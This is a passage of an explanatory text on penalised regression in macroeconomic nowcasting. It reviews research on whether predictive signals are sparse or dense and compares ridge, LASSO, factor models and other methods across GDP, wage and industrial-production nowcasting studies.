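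With 500 observations and 50 predictors, the formulas and cross-validation performed almost equally well, and with 300 predictors cross-validation was slightly better. OLS was worse than both. The theory behind the formulas assumes that the number of predictors stays fixed as the sample grows, and Ω is hard to estimate when there are many predictors. The formulas are therefore most reliable for a regression on a small number of indicators, where a penalty helps least. In a large panel, the λ they give can still serve as a sensible centre for the grid, and it is a warning sign if cross-validation selects a value many times smaller or larger.

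## Whether few or many indicators carry the signal

Cross-validation on a short sample often fails to distinguish a good penalty from a bad one, or to show whether ridge or the LASSO is better, so the choice between them depends partly on a belief about the data. A signal is sparse if a few predictors provide most of the predictive information, and dense if many predictors each provide a little. In the earlier panel of 100 uncorrelated series, the LASSO was far more accurate than ridge when five series carried the signal, and less accurate when all 100 did. Economists disagree about whether macroeconomic data are closer to the sparse or the dense case.

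### Why the ranking depends on the spread

In *The Risk of Machine Learning*, Abadie and Kasy (2017) derived formulas for the expected error of ridge, the LASSO and pretesting. Pretesting keeps an OLS coefficient if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. For uncorrelated predictors, this is the same as post-LASSO. In their main model, each true coefficient is either exactly zero or a draw from a normal distribution.

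Let q be the share of nonzero coefficients and m² their average square, measured in squared OLS standard errors. For uncorrelated predictors, the excess error of ridge relative to that of OLS is

1/(1 + λ)² + q·m² · λ²/(1 + λ)²

The best λ on this scale is 1/(q·m²), which gives

lowest relative error of ridge = q·m² / (1 + q·m²)

Ridge's error depends on q and m only through the product q·m², so ridge does equally well with a few large coefficients or many small ones if the product is the same. The LASSO's error depends on q and m separately. The table applies the formulas to three cases with q·m² = 1, with each method using its best penalty or threshold. The nonzero coefficients have a mean of zero. OLS and the historical mean both have an error of 1.

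| Share of predictors that matter | Typical size of their coefficients, in standard errors | Ridge | LASSO | Pretesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Pretesting does best when the nonzero coefficients are far from zero and easy to recognise. The LASSO is never far behind the best method, and Abadie and Kasy suggest this robustness may explain its popularity. They also found the ideal estimator in this model never sets a coefficient to exactly zero, even if most true coefficients are zero, because noisy data cannot rule out a small effect.

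The formulas require uncorrelated predictors. A forecaster with a macroeconomic panel would first have to turn the indicators into uncorrelated combinations, such as principal components. The comparison would then depend on how many components carry the signal, not how many indicators do.

### A prior that separates selection from shrinkage

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, asked the question about the indicators themselves. A LASSO regression cannot answer it, because the LASSO drops predictors to reduce estimation variance even when all of them matter. Their Bayesian model can reduce the variance in two ways. Each coefficient has the prior distribution

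b(k) = 0 with probability 1 − q

b(k) ~ N(0, σ²γ²) with probability q

The probability of inclusion, q, sets how many predictors enter, and γ² sets how strongly the model shrinks the ones that do. At q = 1 the model is ridge regression. The prior for q is uniform between 0 and 1. So is the prior for the share of variance that p standardised predictors explain,

R² = q·p·γ² / (q·p·γ² + 1)

For a given R², if more predictors enter (a larger q), their coefficients must typically be smaller (a smaller γ). With 130 predictors and an R² of 0.5, the nonzero coefficients have a typical size of 0.39σ if 5 percent of predictors enter, and 0.09σ if all do. The prior therefore allows for a few large coefficients or many small ones, and the data can favour either.

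Giannone and colleagues tested whether the model estimates q correctly by simulating datasets with 100 correlated predictors and 200 observations. Either 5, 10 or 100 of the predictors mattered, and together they explained either 5, 25 or 50 percent of the variance. The most likely value of q was usually close to the truth when they explained 25 or 50 percent. When they explained only 5 percent, it was most often near zero regardless of its true value, so a weak signal tends to look sparse. A LASSO with a theoretical penalty greatly overstated sparsity when all 100 predictors mattered. The model still did well when the errors had heavy tails and a changing variance.

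### Six datasets

Giannone and colleagues then applied the model to six datasets that economists had often used for prediction.

| Target | Possible predictors | Observations | Most likely values of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production, monthly growth | 130 | 659 | around 0.23 |
| Economic growth across countries, 1960–1985 | 60 | 90 | near 1 |
| US equity premium, yearly | 16 | 68 | highest at 1, but almost flat |
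| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | about 1.4 million | between the extremes |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | near 0 |
| US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | near 1 |

Only the murder data gave a clearly sparse result. The industrial production dataset, the closest to nowcasting, is an intermediate case, since 23 percent of 130 series is about 30 predictors. But the data did not show which 30. The model included most series in some draws and left them out of others, probably because many carry similar information. When Giannone and colleagues looked only at draws with a low q, the selected predictors stood out more clearly. An economist who assumes sparsity from the start would therefore find more of it than the data support.

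They also compared forecasts. For industrial production, they first estimated the models on data up to 1969, predicted the 12 months of 1970, and repeated this 45 times, adding a year of data each time. The full model averages the forecasts of many sets of predictors, weighting each set by its probability given the data. Limiting the average to sets of at most five or ten predictors made forecasts less accurate in every dataset except the murder rates. Using only the most probable small set usually made them even less accurate. Versions of the LASSO and post-LASSO improved on the full average in only a few cases, and only slightly.

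These results support averaging models at least as much as they support using many predictors. An average of many sparse models uses many predictors, so a dense forecast can be the most accurate even when only a few predictors matter, as long as nobody knows which ones.

### How much depends on the prior

Fava and Lopes (2020), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, re-estimated the model on five of the six datasets and argued that it is biased towards including predictors. A coefficient very close to zero fits the data about as well as one of exactly zero, so the model often includes predictors that contribute almost nothing. In the equity data, it included two predictors in 46 and 44 percent of draws, although their coefficients were as likely to be negative as positive.

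To test this, Fava and Lopes added two series of random numbers to each dataset. The model included them in 56 and 55 percent of draws for growth across countries, 71 and 48 percent for the equity premium, and 12 and 21 percent for industrial production. They considered the industrial production result reasonable, but 21 percent is not far below the model's most likely figure of 23 percent for the real series. The exact percentages mean little because they drew only one pair of random series per dataset.

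They also replaced the normal distribution for nonzero coefficients with a Student-t distribution, which allows a few coefficients to be much larger than the rest. With four degrees of freedom, the version with the heaviest tails, only seven of the 130 predictors of industrial production entered the model in more than half of the draws, a result many economists would call sparse. Giannone and colleagues had tried a mixture of two normal distributions, one with high variance and one with low, and found results similar to their original ones. The number of relevant predictors therefore depends on the assumed distribution of the coefficients, which 659 months of data were not enough to determine.

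Fava and Lopes say they do not contradict the main conclusion, that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence. The dispute also matters less to a forecaster than it seems, because including a series with a coefficient of 0.001 gives practically the same nowcast as leaving it out.

### Sparse in which columns?

Giannone and colleagues caution that sparsity depends on how the forecaster expresses the predictors. If growth depends only on the first principal component of a panel, a regression on the components needs one nonzero coefficient, while a regression on the original series needs one for every series in that component.

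The study examined the series in their usual form, partly because any relationship can be made to look sparse by choosing predictors afterwards to suit it. In the extreme case, a forecaster could use the fitted forecast as the only predictor. The result for industrial production therefore applies to about 130 particular series, and it is compatible with a signal that a few factors could capture.

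### When every signal is weak

Shen and Xiu (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Weak Signals?*, offer another explanation for the LASSO's poor results in economics. They argue that the main problem may be that the individual signals are weak, whether or not most true coefficients are zero.

Their benchmark is a forecast of zero, which ignores every predictor and is equivalent to forecasting the historical mean when growth is measured as a deviation from its mean. They call signals weak if the ratio of the zero forecast's excess error to the lowest excess error any method could achieve approaches 1 as the sample grows. In their setting, there are at least roughly as many predictors as observations, the total predictable variance shrinks towards zero, and each nonzero coefficient is small relative to its OLS standard error. The share of nonzero coefficients can be large or small.

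Since the ratio of errors approaches 1 for any sensible method, Shen and Xiu compare the differences, scaled up so that they do not vanish. They prove that ridge with a suitable λ has a lower error than the zero forecast. If r is the chosen λ divided by the best one, their formula implies

ridge's gain as a share of its largest possible gain = 2/r − 1/r²

Doubling the penalty λ from its best value keeps 75 percent of the largest possible gain, halving it loses the whole gain, and cutting it to a quarter produces a loss eight times the size of that gain. With weak signals, a forecaster unsure about λ is therefore safer with too much shrinkage than too little. Minimum-norm OLS, which has no explicit penalty, does much worse than the zero forecast.

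The LASSO cannot beat the zero forecast in this setting at any λ, because a penalty heavy enough to exclude the many chance correlations also excludes the weak but real signals. Abadie and Kasy's formulas give a similar result. If all coefficients have a typical size of 0.3 standard errors, the historical mean has a relative error of 0.090. The best ridge penalty lowers this to 0.083, while the best LASSO penalty lowers it by only about 0.00005. If 80 percent of the coefficients are exactly zero and the rest have the same typical size, ridge's gain is still more than 30 times the LASSO's.

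These gains are small in absolute terms. For uncorrelated predictors, Shen and Xiu find that

out-of-sample R² of the best ridge ≈ (T/p) · (R²)²

where the out-of-sample R² is the percentage by which a method reduces the benchmark's squared error, and the R² on the right is the share of variance that the true relationship explains. With 300 quarters, 420 predictors and a true R² of 10 percent, ridge would reduce the squared error by 0.7 percent and the RMSFE by less than 0.4 percent.

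As signals weaken, the best ridge penalty λ grows without limit, at a rate the forecaster doesn't know. Shen and Xiu prove that the λ chosen by K-fold cross-validation grows at the same rate, and that ridge with this λ achieves the same scaled gain as with the best λ. Their proof assumes that observations are independent over time, so it does not directly cover quarterly GDP.

### A win for ridge does not prove density

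Shen and Xiu ran simulations that varied the strength of the signal but not its sparsity. They used 500 observations and 300 predictors, about 20 percent of which mattered, and chose penalties by ten-fold cross-validation. When the predictors explained 5 percent of the variance, ridge beat the zero forecast in more than three quarters of 1,000 samples. The LASSO forecast exactly zero in 360 samples and did worse than the zero forecast in at least a quarter. When the predictors explained 50 percent of the variance, the LASSO's typical gain was about 40 percent larger than ridge's.

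Ridge can therefore win even when only a few indicators carry signal, if those signals are weak. A clear win for the LASSO is more informative, since it suggests that at least some signals are strong enough to stand out.

Shen and Xiu also tested the methods on real datasets, most of them updated versions of those that Giannone and colleagues used. The table gives the out-of-sample R² in percent. The benchmark is a constant or the zero forecast unless another is listed in the row.

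| Target | Ridge | LASSO | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 15.3 | 15.4 | −1,375 |
| US industrial production, compared with an autoregression | 3.5 | 3.7 | −2,939 |
| Economic growth across countries | 6.6 | −14.6 | −837 |
| US equity premium | 0.8 | −12.2 | −81 |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 0.19 | 0.10 | −1.25 |
| Murder rates in US states | 0.5 | −1.0 | −13,198 |

Ridge did better than the LASSO on the murder rates, even though this is the dataset that Giannone and colleagues had found to be sparse. The difference of 1.5 points is modest compared with the LASSO's standard deviation of 2.0 across test samples. It still illustrates that the ranking of the two methods is weak evidence of how many coefficients are nonzero.

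In a test with 119 predictors that began with data up to 1974 and ran to 2019, ridge and the LASSO performed almost equally well for industrial production. Both reduced the RMSFE by slightly under 2 percent compared with an autoregression. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached an R² of 9.1 percent against the same benchmark. Shen and Xiu therefore suggest that weakness matters mainly for nonlinear effects in this dataset.

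OLS's forecast errors were larger than estimation variance can explain. With 119 predictors and the first 179 months of data, the earlier formula gives an excess error of about 2σ², which shrinks as the sample grows. The actual squared error was almost 15 times that of a constant forecast. Changes in the correlations among the indicators are one possible cause.

### The theorem and macroeconomic panels

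The tie for industrial production may arise because macroeconomic data violate one of Shen and Xiu's assumptions. They require the variance of every principal component to stay between two fixed positive limits as the number of predictors grows. The lower limit rules out near-duplicate predictors, such as neighbouring lags of a very persistent series.

The upper limit is a larger problem. In the earlier panel of indicators with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, each additional indicator raises the variance of the first component by 0.5. *Supervised Mixed-Frequency Learning for Macro-Financial Forecasting When Factors are Weak* (Hounyo and Li, 2026) explains that the usual factor model assumes this kind of growth, in proportion to the number of predictors. The assumptions behind factor models therefore conflict with those behind the weak-signal theorem.

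The theorem's conclusion about the LASSO can reverse when the indicators are correlated and their common component carries the signal. Suppose there are 100 standardised indicators, 300 quarters of data and a predictable variance of 0.05σ². If the indicators are uncorrelated and share the signal equally, each has a covariance with growth of 0.022σ, about 0.4 times its standard error, and the LASSO has little chance of using them. If the pairwise correlation is 0.5 and the common component carries the signal, each covariance is 0.16σ, nearly three times its standard error. Almost any single indicator is then useful, and the LASSO can beat the historical mean by choosing a few of them. Ridge also does well in such a panel because it acts much like a factor regression.

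Shen and Xiu extend the theorem to a setting closer to the structure of macroeconomic data, where some regressors with strong signals enter by OLS without a penalty and ridge estimates what the remaining predictors add. The limits on variance then apply only to the part of each remaining predictor that the unpenalised regressors do not explain. If those regressors are the common factors, much of the collinearity disappears from this part. The theorem treats the factors as known, but a nowcaster has to estimate them.

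### A common part plus a sparse part

Beyhum and Striaukas (2023), in *Sparse plus dense MIDAS regressions and nowcasting during the COVID pandemic*, tested models of this type on US GDP growth, but with a sparse penalty on the individual series. Their regression is

y(t) = F(t)′c + x(t)′b + u(t)

where F(t) holds factors extracted from the monthly macroeconomic series and x(t) holds the series themselves, both with polynomial lag weights. The factors enter without a penalty, and a sparse-group LASSO penalty applies to b. Since F already captures the common movement, the coefficients in b measure what a series adds through its own separate movement. If consumer spending rises in line with the business cycle, the factors account for it. If it rises while everything else is flat, b does.

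A second method, sg-LAVA, treats each coefficient as the sum of two parts, with a sparse-group LASSO penalty on one and a ridge penalty on the other. It needs two penalty parameters instead of one.

The panel had 76 monthly macroeconomic and 36 weekly financial series. Beyhum and Striaukas estimated their models on data from 1984 onwards and nowcast 58 quarters, from the start of 2008 to mid-2022, using macroeconomic data as they stood at the time. The table gives RMSFEs relative to an autoregression with four lags.

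| Period and method | Two months before quarter-end | One month before | Quarter-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2019: sparse-group LASSO | 0.827 | 0.837 | 0.733 |
| Ridge | 0.988 | 0.937 | 0.866 |
| OLS on factors | 0.962 | 0.911 | 0.851 |
| sg-LAVA | 0.959 | 0.908 | 0.837 |
| Factors plus sparse-group LASSO | 0.842 | 0.827 | 0.756 |
| 2020–mid-2022: sparse-group LASSO | 0.561 | 0.414 | 0.552 |
| Ridge | 0.582 | 0.482 | 0.584 |
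| OLS on factors | 0.573 | 0.474 | 0.568 |
| sg-LAVA | 0.572 | 0.472 | 0.383 |
| Factors plus sparse-group LASSO | 0.569 | 0.309 | 0.213 |

Before the pandemic, the sparse-group LASSO was clearly more accurate than ridge or the factor regression, and adding factors to it made almost no difference. This is some evidence against the signal consisting only of many weak effects. During the pandemic, adding factors cut the sparse-group LASSO's quarter-end error by about 60 percent. Beyhum and Striaukas conclude that the pandemic combined a common shock to the real economy with shocks specific to particular series.

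Their significance tests support this reading. The sparse part was significant both before the pandemic (p = 0.037) and over the whole period (p = 0.002). The factors were significant only when the sample included the pandemic (p = 0.003, compared with 0.668 before it). The combined model also did better in the accuracy tests over the whole period, but Beyhum and Striaukas warn that such tests may not be valid for penalised regressions with estimated factors.

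The pandemic gain is less certain than its size suggests. It comes from ten quarters, which account for about 97 percent of the autoregression's squared error over the whole period, and the collapse and rebound in mid-2020 probably dominate those ten. The gain also depends on the rest of the model. With a plain LASSO and free lag coefficients, adding factors lowered the pandemic error at quarter-end only from 0.410 to 0.382. Before the pandemic, adding them raised the error at every horizon. Without factors, the plain LASSO's pandemic error of 0.410 was already well below the sparse-group LASSO's 0.552.

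A forecaster may not need to extract the factors. When Beyhum and Striaukas replaced their own factors with the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti index, a published weekly measure of US business conditions, the relative error at quarter-end was about the same, at 0.222 in the pandemic and 0.742 before it. With a financial conditions index, the errors were much higher, at 0.531 and 0.924.

Beyhum and Striaukas (2023) used the same approach in *Factor-augmented sparse MIDAS regressions with an application to nowcasting* to estimate the probability that the economy was in recession. They measured how often a randomly chosen recession quarter received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-recession quarter. At quarter-end, this score was 0.98 for the combined model, 0.96 for the sparse model and 0.74 for factors alone. The test period contained only two recessions. Beyhum and Striaukas consider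 sparse methods sufficient in ordinary times.

### Factors that only a few series share

Extracting factors first has a weakness that the combined model only partly fixes. Principal component analysis ranks combinations of series by variance, so a factor that moves only a few series can rank very low. Hounyo and Li call such factors weak, meaning that they explain little of the panel, though they may predict the target well. Interest-rate and credit spreads are examples, since they involve only a few series. "Weak" has a different meaning in Shen and Xiu's theorem.

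Suppose a panel has 1,500 standardised series and 300 months of data. Five of the series share a factor that gives them pairwise correlations of 0.5, and the others are unrelated noise. The principal component that reflects the factor has a true variance of 3. In a sample of this size, the largest component of pure noise has a variance of about 10, so a forecaster who keeps only the first few components will probably miss the factor. In a panel of only those five series, the factor's component stands out because the other four components have a true variance of 0.5 each.

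The method of Hounyo and Li uses the target to find such groups. It multiplies each series by its slope in a regression of the target on that series, which gives good predictors more weight. It then selects the series most closely related to the target, extracts one factor from them, removes that factor's influence from the data, and repeats these steps for the next factor. A MIDAS regression combines the monthly factors into a quarterly forecast. The method makes a sparse selection of series and then combines them densely, much like Jokubaitis and colleagues' LASSO on principal components.

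Hounyo and Li prove that the forecasts are consistent if some growing group of series strongly reflects all the relevant factors. No method can reliably recover a factor whose variance is no larger than that of the noise in any group.

In an application to eight quarterly US targets, including GDP, inflation and unemployment, forecasts using predictors selected from more than 1,500 monthly series were reportedly more accurate than those from methods based on ordinary principal components. The forecasts looked one quarter to two years ahead, so this is evidence about forecasting rather than nowcasting. The useful predictors changed sharply during the pandemic, when a selection based on earlier data would have been least reliable.

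## Results of nowcasting comparisons

Forecasting contests run many methods on the same data and compare their errors on later quarters. *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, reports one of the broadest. It compares the LASSO and the elastic net with seven traditional models and a range of nonlinear methods for China, France, India, Mauritius, Türkiye and Vietnam.

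### Penalties against bridge equations in six countries

The test covered 25 quarters, from the first quarter of 2018 to the first quarter of 2024, with an expanding estimation window. The penalties came from five-fold cross-validation over 100 values of λ for the LASSO and 3,150 combinations of λ and α for the elastic net. The elastic net grid included α = 0, which is ridge, but ridge was not tested as a separate model.

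The table gives RMSFEs in percentage points of GDP growth. The paper rounds them to whole points, so small differences don't show. "Quarters" is the length of the sample before the first nowcast, and ARIMA is an automatically chosen time-series model that uses only past growth.

| Country | Indicators | Quarters | ARIMA | Bridge | U-MIDAS | U-MIDAS on components | Factor model | LASSO | Elastic net | Random forest |
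|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 90 | 50 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| France | 77 | 71 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| India | 15 | 67 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mauritius | 13 | 15 | 8 | 6 | 13 | 27 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Türkiye | 55 | 51 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Vietnam | 26 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn ranked the dynamic factor model first in two countries, the bridge equation first in two others, and the LASSO or the elastic net first in the remaining two, Türkiye and Mauritius. (The paper's introduction names India instead of Mauritius, which does not match the nowcast errors.) The two penalised regressions usually beat the nonlinear methods, including the random forest.

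Among the unrestricted regressions, U-MIDAS had a larger error than the elastic net in five countries and tied with it in France. Its error was more than twice as large in Mauritius and, allowing for rounding, about two to three times as large in China, Türkiye and Vietnam. U-MIDAS on principal components had a larger error than the elastic net in all six countries. The bridge equation tied with the elastic net in four countries and had a smaller error in India and a larger one in Türkiye.

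However, the penalised regressions received every indicator, while Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn chose the indicators for the traditional models, including the bridge equation, by judgement. They looked for high correlations with growth, started from the LASSO's selection, and then added and removed series to find the set with the lowest error. They do not specify whether they measured this error in the estimation sample or in the test quarters. If they used the test quarters, the bridge equation benefited from hindsight. The machine learning methods had a smaller advantage of the same kind, because the paper reports results from the more accurate of two ways to convert monthly data to quarterly columns.

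A more serious problem is that the paper's errors for the pandemic conflict with its errors for the whole period. For India in 2020 to 2022, it reports an RMSFE of 10 points for both the bridge equation and the factor model. Those 12 quarters are nearly half of the test, so the RMSFE for the whole period would have to be at least 6 points, but the paper reports 3 for the bridge equation and 2 for the factor model. The bridge equation's figures for Türkiye and Vietnam conflict in the same way. If the pandemic figures are correct, the elastic net beat both models in India, and the overall ranking changes.

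Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn also ran a simulation in which an algorithm chose the indicators for the traditional models, using only the estimation sample. The 120 monthly indicators reflected both the factors behind growth and some irrelevant factors. Each of the 500 runs used a random 70 percent of the quarters for estimation and the rest for testing. The table gives RMSFEs relative to an AR(1) when the true relationship was linear.

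| Quarters | Bridge | U-MIDAS | Factor model | Three-pass filter | LASSO | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

When the indicators were not hand-picked, the bridge equation's error was 43 to 60 percent above the elastic net's at these three sample lengths. The algorithm could select up to one indicator for every five quarters, and at that limit the estimation variance is at least 0.25σ² by the OLS formula. Hand-picking may therefore explain why the bridge equation did so much better in the country tests. It may also have done better there because real panels contain a few series, such as industrial production, that measure part of GDP directly, and no simulated indicator did.

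The three-pass regression filter was the strongest unrestricted method in the simulation. It regresses growth on each indicator separately, uses the slopes to combine the indicators into one factor, and then runs OLS of growth on that factor. With one factor to estimate, it beat the elastic net on samples of up to 100 quarters but did worse on longer ones. It also ranked first at every sample length when the true relationship included squared terms or interactions. It did less well in the six countries, with errors of 5 points in both France and Türkiye, compared with 2 and 1 for the elastic net.

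### Dutch GDP in crisis and calm

Results from 25 quarters that include a pandemic are a poor guide to ordinary times. The Dutch test by Kant and colleagues covers 108 quarters, from 1992 to 2018, and separates the crisis from the calm periods. They re-selected the penalties for each nowcast by cross-validation, using only the estimation sample. The table gives RMSFEs relative to the historical mean for nowcasts made in the third month of the quarter.

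| Method | All 108 quarters | Before the crisis (65) | Financial crisis (12) | After the crisis (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Elastic net | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| OLS on factors | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| Autoregression | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

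The first four methods are almost equally accurate over the whole period, but their gains come from different years. About 97 percent of the LASSO's reduction in total squared error comes from the 12 crisis quarters, compared with roughly 75 percent for the factor model and 55 percent for the random forest. Outside the crisis, the LASSO was no more accurate than the historical mean.

OLS on factors is the main unrestricted alternative in the table. Kant and colleagues extracted between one and six factors from the panel, gave each monthly value of a factor its own coefficient, and averaged the resulting nowcasts. Over the whole period, this was no more accurate than the historical mean, and the LASSO's error was 13 percent lower. Restricting the coefficients to a smooth MIDAS curve made the factor regression even less accurate.

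In the first half of the pre-crisis period, the LASSO usually set every coefficient to zero, so its nowcast was the historical mean. This explains its record before the crisis, because growth varied little and most of its apparent relationships with the indicators were noise.

Calm periods were harder for the LASSO once it had begun to use the indicators. Kant and colleagues also divided the quarters by the state of the economy:

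| Method, third month | Recessions (22) | Moderate growth (29) | Expansions (57) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| Elastic net | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| OLS on factors | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

In the second month of the quarter, the LASSO's figure for expansions was 1.22. The historical mean was accurate in expansions, with an RMSFE of 0.39 percentage points compared with 1.20 in recessions, so modest estimation variance was enough to make a nowcast worse than the mean.

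Cross-validation may have added to the problem. A LASSO with a large enough λ reproduces the historical mean, so in principle it should never do much worse than that mean. But cross-validation chooses the λ that minimises squared error over past quarters, and after 2009 those included the crisis, when the indicators were very informative. A penalty that suited the crisis would be too light for the calm years that followed. The second-month nowcasts are consistent with this explanation, since the LASSO's relative RMSFE rose from 1.01 before the crisis to 1.12 after it.

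Kant and colleagues split the errors into bias, which is the absolute value of the average error across quarters, and standard deviation, which measures how much the errors vary around that average. This differs from the theoretical split between shrinkage bias and estimation variance, because the standard deviation also includes unpredictable noise and any shrinkage bias that changes from quarter to quarter.

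| Method, third month | Bias relative to the mean's | Standard deviation relative to the mean's |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 1.04 | 0.86 |
| Elastic net | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Dynamic factor model | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| OLS on factors | 1.25 | 0.98 |

The historical mean had a bias of 0.16 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.65. All of the LASSO's improvement therefore came from its errors being less variable, and its bias accounted for about 8 percent of its mean squared error. The random forest was the only method to reduce both bias and variability at every horizon.

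The factor model outperformed the LASSO and the random forest once more data were available. Two months after the end of the quarter, but before the official GDP figure was released, its relative RMSFE was 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the LASSO and 0.88 for the random forest.

Since no method was most accurate everywhere, Kant and colleagues also combined seven of them. Equal weights gave relative RMSFEs of 0.92 in the second month and 0.88 in the third, while weights estimated by OLS gave 1.05 and 0.93. Even with only seven forecasts to combine, unrestricted regression did worse than equal weighting because the forecasts were similar and the history was short.

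### Singapore's reversal

The LASSO was the most accurate method in the Dutch crisis but the least accurate of the penalised regressions in Singapore during the pandemic. In the doctoral thesis *Opening the Black Box*, Attolico (2025) nowcast quarterly growth from the start of 2017 to mid-2023. The data began in 1990 and had 63 predictors, including five dummy variables for seasons and past economic shocks. Attolico converted all the monthly series to quarterly ones, so there were no monthly lag coefficients to estimate. For each nowcast, Attolico used an automated search to choose the penalty that worked best on the latest 12 quarters, then fitted the model to all past data.

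The table gives RMSFEs in percentage points. Those for the autoregression follow from the published ratios.

| Method | Before Covid (12 quarters) | Covid (4) | After Covid (10) | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.63 | 5.10 | 1.43 | 2.23 |
| Ridge | 0.81 | 1.88 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Elastic net | 0.77 | 1.89 | 1.48 | 1.29 |
| OLS on principal components | 0.91 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.46 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 5.83 | 1.90 | 2.65 |
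| Autoregression, three lags | 1.88 | 7.7 | 1.96 | 3.5 |

The LASSO had the lowest error of the three penalised regressions before and after the pandemic. In the four pandemic quarters, its error was 2.7 times that of ridge, and those quarters account for about 80 percent of its total squared error. The elastic net stayed close to ridge during the pandemic and close to the LASSO afterwards, which gave it the lowest error overall.

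OLS on principal components had by far the lowest error in the table during the pandemic, so a forecaster comparing the methods at the end of 2020 would have chosen it. Over the next ten quarters it had the highest error. Over all 26 quarters it was about as accurate as ridge.

One plausible reason for the LASSO's failure is that a lockdown moves many series at once, and a regression on only a few of them misses the shock if those few do not move. Ridge and component regressions put weight on many series, so they pick up a common shock. Consistent with this explanation, Beyhum and Striaukas found that common factors improved a sparse model of US growth in the pandemic. The tuning may also have contributed, because the 12 quarters used to set the penalty for early 2020 were all calm.

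Neither explanation accounts for the Dutch result, since the financial crisis was also a common shock. But the crisis built up over several quarters, and the LASSO could re-estimate its coefficients as the recession progressed. The two tests cover only one crisis in each country and use different predictors and tuning, so they cannot show which difference mattered.

The ranking also depended on the period in Türkiye, though less strongly. The elastic net ranked first in the IMF comparison. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn repeated the exercise for 2012 to 2017, when the economy was more stable, and the top three models were the bridge equation, the random forest and the factor model.

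### A contest that includes OLS on every predictor

Unlike these tests, a study from the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) ran OLS on the full set of indicators, with wage growth as the target. The bank's staff regularly interview firms about business conditions, and have written up about 22,000 meetings since 2001. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), Gray, Lattimore and colleagues used keyword counts and language models to turn these notes into quarterly series on how often firms discussed wages and labour, the tone they used, and the wage growth they reported.

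The bank's existing model was an OLS regression with four predictors: the previous quarter's wage growth, inflation expectations and two measures of slack in the labour market. Gray and colleagues added 22 liaison series and one lag of each, for a total of 48 predictors. They made 39 nowcasts, from March 2015 to September 2024, using an expanding window that began with 36 quarters of data. The table gives RMSFEs in percentage points of quarterly wage growth.

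| Model | 2015–2019 (20 quarters) | 2015–2024 (39 quarters) |
|---|---|---|
| OLS, 4 predictors | 0.089 | 0.192 |
| Ridge, 4 predictors | 0.058 | 0.176 |
| LASSO, 4 predictors | 0.061 | 0.182 |
| Elastic net, 4 predictors | 0.059 | 0.177 |
| OLS, 48 predictors | 3.093 | 2.236 |
| Ridge, 48 predictors | 0.064 | 0.152 |
| LASSO, 48 predictors | 0.055 | 0.153 |
| Elastic net, 48 predictors | 0.061 | 0.154 |
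| Published nowcast, with staff judgement | 0.069 | 0.133 |

Before 2020, OLS with all 48 predictors had an error almost 35 times that of the four-predictor model. This fits the theory of OLS closely, because the sample grew from 36 to 55 quarters during those 20 nowcasts and passed the point where the number of coefficients equals the number of observations and the expected error is infinite. These nowcasts account for about 98 percent of the 48-predictor regression's total squared error. From 2020 on, with samples of 56 to 74 quarters, its RMSFE was about 0.44, compared with 0.26 for the four-predictor model and 0.21 for ridge and the LASSO on the same 48 predictors.

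The gain from penalising just four predictors is harder to explain. Ridge lowered the small model's error by 35 percent before 2020. But the OLS formula implies that estimation variance raised that model's RMSFE by only about 4 to 6 percent, so removing all of it could not produce that gain. Gray and colleagues say the penalty extracts a combined signal from the two measures of slack, the unemployment gap and the underutilisation gap. If these two stopped moving together as they had before 2015, the OLS nowcasts would have lost more accuracy than the ridge ones.

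Before the pandemic, adding the liaison series lowered the best error only slightly, from 0.058 to 0.055. The series helped more afterwards. In the year to September 2022, the small OLS model nowcast wage growth of 2.7 percent, when the actual figure was 3.4 percent. Gray and colleagues calculate that the liaison series would have cut that error from 0.7 to about 0.2 percentage points. The published nowcasts were still the most accurate over the whole period, mainly because staff judgement was so accurate in the first half of 2020.

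The design has a small look-ahead bias because the language models that processed the notes did not exist for most of the test period. The improvements were similar but slightly weaker with the keyword series alone.

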